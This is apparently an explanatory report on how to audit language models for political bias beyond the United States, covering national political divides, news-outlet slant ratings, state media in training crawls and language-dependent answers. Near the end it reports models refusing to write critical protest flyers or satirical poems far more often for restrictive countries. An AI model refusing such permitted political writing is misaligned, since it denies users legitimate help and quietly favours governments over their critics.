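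The Indian parties are the BJP, Congress and the Communist Party of India (Marxist). Candidates from outside these three won 200 of the 543 seats in the 2024 lower-house election. The Samajwadi Party alone won 37, while the Communist Party of India (Marxist) won four. The 11 themes, which include integrity, competence and tolerance of dissent, are the same for both countries. Caste appears in the extreme prompts only in generic claims about a leader who abolishes all caste and racial divides, not as a policy on which Indian parties disagree.

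The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Mistral Large and Mistral Medium, without giving version numbers for the last four. It reports "bias rates" between 91.6% and 100%, but it counted a model as biased on a prompt if the model chose one of the names in all three runs instead of refusing. The rate therefore mainly measures how rarely the models refuse. The direction of the choices is more informative. For positive descriptions, the models chose Democrats 600 times and Republicans 48 times. For negative descriptions, they chose Republicans 580 times and Democrats 43 times.

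That gap is very large, but some of it may not be bias. The Republican leaders in the test are Donald Trump, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, and the descriptions include "multiple legal indictments" and "involvement in political scandals". Trump faced four indictments in 2023, and Nixon resigned over Watergate. A model trained on these facts will choose them for those prompts even if it favors neither party. The India portion of the test has the same problem, because its extreme descriptions include illegally arresting opposition leaders and Indira Gandhi is one of its five leaders. Her government jailed much of the opposition during the Emergency of 1975–77.

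The Indian results showed no consistent lean. The BJP received the most positive and the most negative choices of the three parties. The models mostly treated the former BJP prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee favourably and both Gandhis unfavourably, while Narendra Modi's results were balanced. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the sharper American pattern reflects the dominance of Western training data. The pattern could also come from the choice of names, since a different set of three presidents from each party might have produced a smaller gap.

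In Israel, "left" and "right" refer mainly to positions on the conflict with the Palestinians and the future of the occupied territories. Religion is a separate divide. Yisrael Beiteinu is a nationalist party on the right, but it opposes exempting ultra-Orthodox men from military service as firmly as many on the left do. An Israeli corpus needs texts from ultra-Orthodox, religious-nationalist and secular parties, and from the parties that mainly represent Arab citizens. If all the right-wing texts come from one of these groups, the auditor can't tell whether the model is reacting to nationalism or to religion.

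Kenya is the hardest of the three countries to cover with a left-right test set. Its politicians win national elections by building coalitions of ethnic communities, and the coalitions' programmes are often very similar, so any "left" or "right" label would be largely the auditor's invention. The corpus should instead cover leaders with a base in each of the large communities, including the Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Luo, Luhya and Kamba, and the issues they compete over, such as land, public appointments and spending on their regions. Its sources also need dates, because alliances change between elections and sometimes within a single term.

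### Government against opposition: WorldPOLL

If each country needs its own divides, it is hard for an auditor to compare twenty countries. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing governments with their oppositions. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, covers 23 countries, including Spain, India, Israel and Kenya, but not the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan.

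The researchers began with 108,125 posts on X by 216 politicians from 27 countries, written between January 2023 and April 2026, and translated them into English where necessary. They removed reposts, very short posts, greetings, and posts with links or mentions of other users. A small language model then picked out the 30,226 controversial posts. The researchers grouped each bloc's posts by meaning into 100 clusters and kept the most typical post from each. Four countries had too few posts, and the other 23 supplied 100 posts for each bloc, or 4,600 in all.

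In a check against human judgements, the language model found only 65% of the controversial posts, and 14% of those it selected were not controversial. Choosing one post per cluster gives a subject that a party mentions once a year the same weight as one it raises every day. This helps cover many topics, but the result is not a representative sample of what the party says.

To find a model's stance on a post, the researchers asked it five multiple-choice questions and had it write a reply and a comment for sharing the post. They discarded the many cases in which the answers contradicted each other. In a check of 2,000 cases with Gemma-3-12B, the multiple-choice answers agreed with each other well enough in 1,460, and all three methods gave the same stance in only 714.

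The study tested nine models and published results for five places: the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine. Most models favoured the Democrats over the Republicans. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling bloc and opposed 17%, while it supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any bloc, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political view.

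Comparing governments with oppositions works in Kenya, where a left-right label would mean little, and it can reveal a model that favours whoever is in power. The comparison also uses real posts, so nobody has to invent a party's opinions. But the labels depend on the date. Osman and colleagues count the Democrats as the opposition, even though Joe Biden was president for about three-fifths of the period that the posts cover, so some "opposition" posts may be a governing party's defence of its own record. Britain has the same problem, since Labour moved from opposition to government in July 2024. One post printed in the paper promises the change that "Labour offers", which sounds like a party trying to win power.

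Hungary is especially hard to label because it held a parliamentary election in April 2026, the month the researchers collected the posts. They do not list the politicians or give the date they fixed the labels, so readers cannot tell from the paper how they handled the election. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had governed throughout the preceding three years. If the government changes, an auditor who assigns labels by the election winner will mark three years of a ruling party's posts as "opposition".

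A government can also change its allies without an election. Raila Odinga led Kenya's opposition in 2023, but politicians from his party joined the cabinet in 2024. Spain's Socialist-led government has relied on the votes of Catalan and Basque parties that hold no ministries, so neither "government" nor "opposition" describes those parties well.

Even with correct dates, "opposition" often combines parties that have little in common. In the Israeli parliament elected in 2022, the opposition included both Yisrael Beiteinu and Hadash–Ta'al, an alliance supported mainly by Arab citizens. Suppose two such parties each supply half of an opposition bloc's posts, and a model supports 80% of one party's posts and 20% of the other's. If it also supports 50% of the government's posts, it will look even-handed, because its average support for the opposition is 50% despite the 60-point gap between the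 two parties.

The comparison can also miss a country's main dispute when both blocs write a lot about something they agree on. All the models supported both Ukrainian blocs, probably because politicians on both sides wrote so much about defending the country against Russia. This result shows the models' stance on the war, but not how they would treat Ukraine's parties in an argument about corruption or pensions.

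Most of these problems can be fixed because the researchers recorded the author and time of every post. An auditor can use these records to look up each author's party and whether it was in government on the day of the post, then report results for each opposition party separately. With 100 posts per bloc, some of those parties would have only a handful, so the auditor would have to draw more from the original 30,226. A comparison within one country would also require labeling each post by the local divide, such as independence in Spain or religion in Israel.

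## How can news outlets be placed politically outside the United States?

Once an auditor knows a country's main political divides, they need to work out where each outlet stands on them. Few newspapers announce their politics, so researchers infer an outlet's slant in four main ways: from raters' judgements, the politics of its audience, the language of its articles, or its endorsements and owners. All four methods can work abroad if people who know the country repeat the work there. Using existing labels from the United States often fails, either because their scale is based on American politics or because they don't cover the outlet.

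### Ratings by panels

AllSides, an American company, rates news outlets using two methods. In a blind survey, people from across the political spectrum rate articles without knowing who published them. In an editorial review, a panel with members from the left, centre and right reads an outlet's recent work and agrees on a score. AllSides wants its ratings to reflect "the average judgment of all Americans". That is a sensible aim for American outlets, but a foreign outlet's rating would measure how it looks from the United States.

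AllSides' rating and survey of the BBC don't show how the broadcaster treats Labour, Reform UK or the Scottish National Party. AllSides' *BBC News* page rates the BBC "Center", although two years of reviews averaged −0.94, very close to "Lean Left". The panel overrode that figure and kept the score at −0.8. The articles the panel read in July 2024 were mostly about American politics, including Donald Trump's choice of running mate and a senator's bribery conviction. In AllSides' *Survey* of 796 people, 55% placed the BBC left of centre and 18% right of centre.

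Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that academics often use, relies on its own researchers and a primary editor who has the final word. Its *Methodology* requires them to read at least 10 headlines and five full articles from an outlet. They then score the outlet from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on economics, social values, balance in news reporting and bias in editorials. The first two scores count for 35% each and the last two for 15% each. An overall score between −1.9 and +1.9 is rated "Least Biased".

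The site acknowledges that its scale is still mainly tailored to American politics. An outlet that supports a market economy with a large welfare state and strong labour protections scores −5 on economics, although Sweden's centre-right parties accept much of that programme. As in the Dutch example, averaging economic and cultural scores can also make strong views look centrist. A Polish newspaper close to PiS might score −5 on economics, +7.5 on social values, and +2.5 each for a mild right-wing slant in its news and its editorials. Its weighted total would be −1.75 + 2.63 + 0.38 + 0.38, or about +1.6, which counts as "Least Biased".

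In Bangladesh, the scale mixes left-right position with support for the government. Media Bias/Fact Check's *BDNews24* entry labels that site "Left-Center" and cites pro-government propaganda among its reasons. The *JagoNews24* entry combines the same label with a mild pro-government lean. An auditor needs to know whether such an outlet favours the left or whoever is in power, and which government the raters had in mind, since the Awami League's long rule ended in August 2024.

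Ad Fontes Media, another American company, has gone furthest in adapting its ratings. Its *White Paper* (2021) defined bias by the policy positions of current American officials. By May 2026, according to its *Yes, We Rate International Sources, Too* (2026), specially trained analysts had rated more than 430 foreign websites on the political spectrum of each site's own country. This is an improvement, but most of the analysts read non-English sites in translation. The labels also can't be pooled across countries, because "centre-right" now refers to different positions in Germany and the United States.

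Raters disagree even about famous outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check puts *The Economist* in the centre, while AllSides and Ad Fontes put it slightly to the left. Such differences can change the result of an audit, as Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) found in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They measured how much Twitter's ranking algorithm increased the reach of tweets compared with a feed in date order. With AllSides labels, the algorithm boosted partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones. With Ad Fontes labels, partisan left-wing outlets got a relatively small boost of 10.5%. The study compared parties in seven countries but outlets only in the United States.

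### An audit that had to drop Brazil

Missing ratings are a bigger problem than disputed ones. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) collected 143,976 results from Google's News tab over three weeks, using popular searches in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. To test whether Google favoured one political side, they used slant labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. Most Brazilian outlets had no label, so they left Brazil out of this test, even though it had supplied 53,125 of the results, more than either of the other countries.

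The British and American lists had large gaps too. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 951 of the 3,082 outlets. Hernandes and Corsi asked GPT-4o to label the rest, with the option to decline, which added 307 labels and left 1,824 outlets unlabelled. The labelled outlets still accounted for 72% of the results, because large outlets are more likely to have a rating. One of the researchers checked a tenth of GPT-4o's labels. Each one either marked a sports outlet as having no political bias or matched the ratings of AllSides and Ad Fontes, so this check also relied on American raters.

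The audit found a slight left lean in the British and American results. In Brazil, *Veja*, a large conservative weekly, appeared for only 27 searches, although it had published articles on at least 19 other topics in the sample. Without political labels for *Veja*'s competitors, nobody can tell whether Google puts conservative Brazilian outlets at a disadvantage or just ranks *Veja* low.

Labelling all 1,226 Brazilian outlets by hand would have been a large job, but ten of them supplied 29% of the Brazilian results. A few Brazilian media scholars could probably have labelled enough of the biggest outlets for a rough comparison. The smaller ones would still be unlabelled, which matters when testing whether a system ignores small opposition websites.

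### The politics of the audience

A second approach looks at who reads an outlet. Yang, Xie and Wu (2023), in *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic*, did this for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Spain, France, Germany and Turkey. They started with about a billion tweets on COVID-19 from March to November 2020 and proceeded in three steps:

1. They found politicians' Twitter accounts and labelled them using Wikipedia's descriptions of their parties as left or right.
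2. They spread these labels through each country's network of retweets. A user who mostly retweets left-wing politicians, or people who retweet them, scores close to −1. The equivalent user on the right scores close to +1.
3. For each outlet, they averaged the scores of all the users in a country who had shared a link to it.

The political leaning of an outlet's audience can vary by country. CNN's audience average ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 across the eight countries. It was close to zero in France and Spain, and slightly right of zero in Turkey. The audiences of Fox News (0.32 to 0.65) and the far-right site Breitbart (0.5 to 0.85) leaned right in every country. An auditor who gave CNN one label for all eight countries would be wrong about its audience in several of them.

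The scores also depend heavily on who uses Twitter in each country, so they don't establish that CNN appeals to the Turkish right. For example, if every user were placed at either −1 (left) or +1 (right), an outlet that all users were equally likely to share would have a score equal to the proportion of right-leaning users minus the proportion of left-leaning users.

| Country | Left-leaning users in the study | Score of an outlet that all users share equally |
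|---|---|---|
| Australia | 71% | −0.42 |
| United States | 69.8% | −0.40 |
| France | 40.6% | +0.19 |
| Turkey | 38.4% | +0.23 |

CNN's score in Turkey is therefore about what an outlet with no special appeal to either side would get. The most-shared outlets in Australia all had averages left of zero, probably for the same reason. Yang and colleagues advise readers to compare scores with one another rather than treat them as absolute positions. Subtracting the national average from each score would be a simple first correction.

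The researchers also tested whether "left" meant roughly the same thing in different countries by looking at people who retweeted users in two countries. In most cases, those who retweeted the left in the United States also retweeted the left in the other country. The exceptions were France and Turkey, two of the countries where CNN's scores looked most surprising.

Within a country, the method's scores agree fairly well with a survey of news audiences. The correlation was 0.8 or more in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.7 or more in Spain and France, but only 0.5 in Germany. Of the 15 most-shared sites in each country, the method also scored 12 in Spain, 12 in Turkey, 11 in France and seven in Germany that neither AllSides nor Media Bias/Fact Check had rated.

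Its reach is limited, though. Yang and colleagues had to exclude 12 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, because they could find Twitter accounts for fewer than 40% of the politicians. Twitter, now X, has since made large-scale data much more expensive. Surveying people about their politics and reading avoids both problems, but it costs more and covers fewer outlets.

An outlet's audience is only indirect evidence of what it publishes. People may read a newspaper for its football coverage or share an article because it annoys them. The audience's average political position also doesn't show how widely its views range. Raters place both *Politico* and CBS News on the centre-left, but *Politico*'s American audience was mostly on the left, while CBS News had many readers on both the left and the right.

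The method allows starting labels other than "left" and "right". In Spain, a researcher could run it once with left-wing and right-wing politicians and again with supporters and opponents of Catalan independence. Each outlet would then have two scores, one for each divide.

### The language of the articles

Researchers can also measure slant from the text. In one version, they find phrases that politicians on one side use far more than politicians on the other, then count these phrases in newspapers. American Republicans, for example, have often said "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". *LLMs left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) describes American research of this kind, in which a newspaper's measured slant tended to match the politics of the places where it circulated.

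Researchers have to rebuild the phrase list for each country, and the result depends on which politicians they compare. Catalan nationalists often say "the Spanish state" where other politicians say "Spain", so that phrase helps sort newspapers by their view of independence but not by economic policy. A newspaper that repeats a party's slogan to attack it can also look like a supporter, because the method counts the phrase either way.

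Another version measures sentiment towards politicians. *MediaRank* (Ye, 2019) described an automated system that tracked more than 50,000 news sources in 68 countries and estimated each outlet's slant by comparing how positively it wrote about people from left-wing and right-wing parties. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, the sources the system ranked highest for overall quality disproportionately favoured left-wing parties.

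Sentiment is easy to compute at this scale but hard to interpret. A factual report on a minister's corruption trial contains many negative words, whatever the reporter's politics. Governments also make more decisions than oppositions and attract more criticism for them. An outlet that criticises every government equally could therefore appear to change sides after an election. Comparing outlets' coverage of the same event would help.

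### Endorsements and owners

A researcher can place a newspaper by recording which party its editorials endorse just before an election. Endorsements are direct evidence because the editors state their preference themselves, but they reflect a choice at one moment, often influenced by who the editors think will win. Britain's *Sun* backed Labour from 1997 to 2005, the Conservatives from 2010 to 2019, and Labour again in 2024, though its views on tax and immigration probably changed much less. German newspapers rarely endorse a party, and British broadcasters are not allowed to.

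Ownership is easier to look up, but the evidence on its value is mixed. AllSides ignores it because its *Editorial Philosophy* limits the assessment to content. Hernandes and Corsi describe American research that supports this choice, which found that newspapers with the same owner took different political positions to suit their readers. That finding may not hold where owners care more about political influence or government contracts than about sales.

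In 2023, as Vincent Bolloré's media group was taking over France's *Le Journal du Dimanche*, the paper's managers appointed a former editor of the far-right weekly *Valeurs actuelles* to run it, despite a strike that lasted nearly six weeks. A label from 2022 would be badly out of date. A change of owner is therefore a good reason to rate an outlet again, though it is weak evidence of what the new rating should be. State ownership needs its own scale because governments use it so differently.

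### Schemes for whole media systems

Comparative researchers have also tried to classify whole countries. Their central idea is political parallelism, meaning how closely a country's outlets line up with its parties or political camps. Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini made the term popular in their 2004 book *Comparing Media Systems*. They compared Western countries on parallelism, the newspaper industry, the professional standing of journalists and the role of the state, and described three models:

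- In the liberal model, found in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, the press is mostly commercial and the state plays a limited role.
- In the democratic corporatist model, found in Germany and the Nordic countries, newspapers have historical ties to parties, but journalists also have strong professional norms.
- In the polarised pluralist model, found in Spain, Italy and Greece, outlets are closely tied to party politics and the state has a strong role. France comes close to this model.

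These models help an auditor decide what kind of label to use. Where parallelism is high, the auditor may be able to label a newspaper by the party or camp it supports. But an outlet may publish columnists from several camps where parallelism is low, and a label for the whole outlet will hide that variety.

A country's model cannot replace ratings of its individual outlets. Britain belongs to the liberal group, yet its national newspapers are openly partisan. Yang and colleagues found that Twitter users in the four English-speaking countries formed similar left and right camps, as expected from the models, but users in Spain, Germany and Turkey also formed two camps. They note that the framework predates social media. It also covers only Western democracies, so it is least useful in the countries where ready-made ratings are hardest to find.

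In the European Media Systems Survey, run in 2010 and 2013, national experts rated the political ties of major outlets. It is probably the closest media equivalent to the Chapel Hill survey, and its design is worth copying. Its scores are now mainly of historical use. For example, *Népszabadság*, a leading left-leaning newspaper in Hungary at the time of the surveys, closed in 2016.

### Which axis divides French outlets?

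The methods so far have mostly assumed that outlets divide mainly into left and right. Cointet, Cardon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem*, tested this assumption on 421 French outlets, using data from 2018 and 2019. They recorded which sites linked to which, then used a statistical model to group outlets that gave and received links in similar patterns.

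The sharpest division was between mainstream outlets and what the researchers call the "counter-informational space", a group of far-right, conspiracy and alternative-health sites. These sites linked to the rest of the media but received less than 10% of all links, mostly from one another. The left-leaning *Libération* and the right-leaning *Le Figaro* were both in the most central group. A left-right split appeared only at a lower level, among outlets with a strong political line.

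Cointet and colleagues then analysed about 368,000 Twitter users who followed at least three members of the French parliament. The economic left-right axis was the second dimension of this network, so another difference explained more of whom people followed. That difference may have been attitudes to elites. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) reports that French Twitter users on the right were 1.5 times as likely to share false news as those on the left, while users with the strongest anti-elite views were seven times as likely as those with the weakest. This evidence is indirect because it concerns who shares false news rather than the slant of outlets.

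A French corpus therefore needs to label each outlet's relationship to the establishment as well as its left-right position. A chatbot that cites *Libération* and *Le Figaro* equally often is balanced between left and right but may never cite an anti-establishment outlet. Leaving them out may be defensible, since many such sites publish falsehoods, but the auditor should record reliability separately so that readers can see why the outlets are missing.

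Link patterns alone aren't enough to label outlets by slant. The researchers named the groups by hand, and the group they called "right wing" includes *Valeurs actuelles* but also Yagg, an LGBT news site, and Oumma.com, a Muslim one. The most central group includes the sports newspaper *L'Équipe*.

### Can language models rate outlets?

Language models could rate the many outlets that have no rating, but the evidence for using them is weaker outside English-speaking countries. Hernandes and Corsi gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 news sites, with no internet access, and asked it to label each site on a seven-point scale. Its labels correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but it left about two-thirds of the sites unrated, especially less popular ones. The correlation was strongest in English-speaking countries and fell to 0.65 for a group of 452 sites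 from other countries.

The high figure may also partly reflect memorization, since Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. In that case, the model would do best on outlets that already have a rating, where the auditor doesn't need its help. Strategic-culture.org, a Russian site, was the only one the two placed at opposite extremes. Media Bias/Fact Check called it far right and GPT-4 called it far left, perhaps because an American scale doesn't fit a Russian outlet well.

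In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) used local labels instead. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether each of 20 Bangladeshi outlets was close to the Awami League, close to the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) or independent. They compared the answers with the majority view of 32 people from journalism and media studies, many of them apparently students. Depending on the model, between 10% and 80% of the labels differed from that view, including 40% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-4o.

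Gemini 1.5 Flash got the best score by calling all 20 outlets independent, as the human raters had done for 19 of them. (That should give an error rate of 5% rather than the reported 10%, so there seems to be an error in the figures.) A model can therefore do well on this test without knowing anything about the Bangladeshi press.

The human labels are also doubtful. The raters placed only one outlet with the Awami League, *Prothom Alo*, which the party's leader, Sheikh Hasina, had in 2023 called an enemy of the party during a speech in parliament. They called *The Daily Sangram* independent, although it is widely seen as the voice of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party that was not among the options. The study is good evidence that the models disagreed with these raters, but weaker evidence about who was right. *Read Between the Lines* avoids party labels and instead sorts Bangla articles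 into government-leaning, government-critical and neutral.

Prama and Islam also had the models rate the outlets' credibility. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other but only at 0.45 with the human raters' ratings. A majority vote among several models is therefore a poor safeguard, because the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

Newer studies of credibility ratings are more encouraging, though credibility is not the same as slant. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 47 American and German outlets. The models agreed closely with expert ratings and less closely with public opinion. On American outlets, their ratings were closest to the views of people on the centre-left, while the German results showed no clear pattern. In *The simulation of judgment in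 LLMs* (2025), models recognised 85–97% of the outlets that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they also tended to classify right-leaning outlets as unreliable when NewsGuard did not.

Most of these models are now old. A current one with web search could do much better, because it could read an outlet's recent articles and look up its owner before answering. It would be useful for drafting the labels, especially if it had to quote the passages behind each one. People who know the country's press should then check a sample, including small outlets and ones in minority languages.

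An auditor should not use even a very good model to label the outlets in an audit of that same model. Suppose a chatbot misclassifies a pro-government website as neutral. It may therefore cite the site often, and it will label the site "centre" when the auditor asks. The citations will then look balanced because the same mistake affected both the citations and the labels.

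## What changes when the government controls the news or bans opposition?

Slant labels help an auditor only if a country's outlets disagree with each other, and many governments try to prevent that. In its press freedom ranking, Reporters Without Borders now rates conditions in over half the world as "difficult" or "very serious" (De Ruiter, 2026, *Global press freedom at lowest level in 25 years*).

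The difficulty of an audit depends on whether critics can still publish legally. In Turkey some can, at a risk, so an auditor can build a two-sided corpus with enough work. In China or North Korea they can't, so the auditor has to look for opposition sources abroad or in old archives, or do without them.

### Seven levels of control

The most useful labels for such countries come from State Media Monitor, a project that rates state and public outlets in 170 countries. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out the three things its researchers assess:

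- Funding: whether direct state support makes up at least half of the outlet's annual budget.
- Ownership and governance: whether the government owns most of the outlet, or appoints most of its board on political grounds.
- Editorial control: whether journalists can decide what to cover without direction from officials or their allies.

| Level | Mostly state-funded? | State-owned or state-run? | Does the government control coverage? |
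|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured public or state-managed | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Captured private | Depends on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent, state-funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent, state-managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent public | No | No | No |

*Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) rated 392 of 606 outlets state-controlled and another 120 captured, about 85% in total. Only 19 were independent public media.

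Editorial control matters most for a corpus and is the hardest of the three to judge. The project's researchers interviewed 363 local experts and journalists but analysed news items only in selected countries. Captured private media are especially hard to document because officials work through intermediaries. Hungary's government, for example, reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation without officially owning any. CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026), a report on media pluralism, therefore classifies outlets as pro-government or independent instead of public or private.

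The labels show who controls an outlet, but not its slant on every subject. Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled because of its ties to Qatar, but its articles on Egypt don't give the Egyptian government's view. The labels also put Catalonia's regional broadcaster on the same level as China's Xinhua news agency, although Catalans can choose among many rival outlets and most Chinese readers can't. An auditor therefore also needs to know what else people in the country can legally read.

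Ratings can change quickly. South Korea's KBS was rated "captured" in 2024 and "independent public" in 2025, after a change of government and a new broadcasting law. Poland's public broadcaster TVP moved up to an independent rating after the PiS government lost power.

### What the web crawls contain

AI companies train language models largely on text that automated programs, called crawlers, collect from the web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used State Media Monitor's labels to measure how much of that text comes from state media. They linked the rated outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted the matching pages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of training text. The resulting open dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many pages appear in several crawls, so an auditor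 building a source corpus can choose from about 58 million different articles.

For their main analysis, Li and colleagues grouped the three levels with government control of coverage as "controlled" and the other four as "independent". Among state media pages in the English crawls, the controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

It would be easy to conclude from this that government propaganda has flooded the English web. But state media make up a tiny and shrinking part of it, and multiplying the published shares gives a different picture:

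| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supply only slightly more of the English text than they did in 2013, but independent outlets have almost disappeared from it. The change came in two steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues think was probably because publishers blocked crawlers. If so, the BBC and similar broadcasters have made the remaining sample more one-sided by blocking them.

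The 93% figure also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year since 2013. With the 2022 ratings, the figure still rises, from 33% to 82%, but ends 11 points lower.

In 2025, State Media Monitor downgraded the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, to state-controlled after the Trump administration took direct control of it. The agency accounts for about 9.2 million of the dataset's English pages, more than all of Russia's state media (8.3 million), so American broadcasters are the largest national source of "controlled" English text. Most of that text dates from years when they would have counted as independent. An auditor should label each article by the outlet's status on the day of publication, though the dataset does not yet allow this.

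State media make up a much larger part of the web in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. A little under three-fifths of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets rated as controlled, and the rest come from unrated outlets. Radio Free Asia, which long ran a Uyghur service critical of China, also counts as controlled, so the 17.8% can't be read as the share of text written by Beijing.

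The dataset leaves out most private news and under-represents countries such as India, whose state media are mainly radio and television and publish little on the web.

### Retrieval from one government's media

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model bases its answers on these articles. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and asked about each one in English and in the claimants' languages. The model had to name the country the territory belongs to. The researchers scored the answers in three ways:

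1. Factuality is how often the English answer matches the one given by Wikipedia.
2. Consistency is how often the answers to the same question in different languages agree.
3. Geopolitical bias compares two rates of agreement with Wikipedia: *C*, for questions in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N*, for questions in the other claimants' languages. The score is (*C* − *N*)/*N*. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, the bias is 100%.

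The retrieval pool varied in two ways. The articles were either in English, and so mostly for foreign readers, or in each country's own languages. The model read either articles from only the country whose language the question was in or articles from all the claimants.

English articles from one country produced the most bias, pushing the bias score above 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B. Pooling the claimants' articles made the answers more consistent and less biased for every model, but also gave the lowest factuality. Across the 16 combinations of model and state media pool, factuality fell in eight, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. With Wikipedia as the pool, it rose in seven of eight.

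The consistency result is more informative than the factuality one. Wikipedia is a questionable standard for judging who owns a territory that two governments claim, and a model may change its answer after reading both sides' arguments without becoming less accurate. The experiment also used older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Li and colleagues leave it to later work to check whether the results hold for newer ones.

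An auditor who wants to match Russian and Ukrainian state media by topic will find it much easier in the original languages, although more people can read and check the English editions. Li and colleagues sorted the facts reported by each side into topics. In English, Russian outlets covered the whole world while Ukrainian ones wrote mostly about Ukraine, and only 92 of 1,476 topics had at least ten facts from each side before February 2022. In Russian and Ukrainian, 197 of 247 topics did.

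### From state media to the model's answers

A government's articles can also influence a model through training, without retrieval. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *State media control influences large language models*, in most detail for China. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long stretches of wording shared with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched.

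Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so an auditor who excludes state media by web address would miss most of the copied text. Comparing the wording of articles would catch much more of it.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect in the same direction, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages. The scripted content therefore seems to matter, not just the language.

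The evidence on commercial models is less direct because their training data are secret. GPT and Claude models, given the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media, completed 3% to almost 10% of them word for word. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese and English answers about equally often.

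Waight and colleagues then tested models on 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, though it fits the Chinese findings. The main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and older Claude models, but the researchers report replicating three of the six studies with the newest models available at publication.

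A Chinese-made model may lean the same way for another reason. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. An audit of the answers alone can't separate the effect of these rules from the effect of the training data.

These findings show that a poorly chosen reference point can make an audit misleading. If an auditor treats the average position of a country's legal newspapers as unbiased and measures how far a model departs from it, a model that has absorbed the government's line will depart very little and pass, while one that also reports what the government's critics say will look biased.

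### Democracy, dictatorship and refusals

In countries where the government controls the news or bans opposition, the main divide is often between the government and the people who want to replace the system, which a left-right scale doesn't capture. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss et al., 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on a scale from democracy to authoritarianism, in English and Mandarin. One test measured agreement with 30 authoritarian statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Most models leaned against authoritarianism, but less so in Mandarin.

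In another test, the researchers asked the eight models 39 survey questions about the leader of each of 197 countries and scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). All eight rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. But six also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, so part of the change is a generally friendlier tone.

The gap between the two groups of leaders is a better guide. It shrank in Mandarin for six models, including DeepSeek V3, where it fell from 0.18 to 0.05, and grew slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta. Most of these models therefore seem to distinguish less between democratic and authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. The test covers only leaders in office, so it can't show how a model treats their opponents.

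The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, came closer to that question by asking models to help a government's critics. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address. Five of the places it asked about actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

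| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
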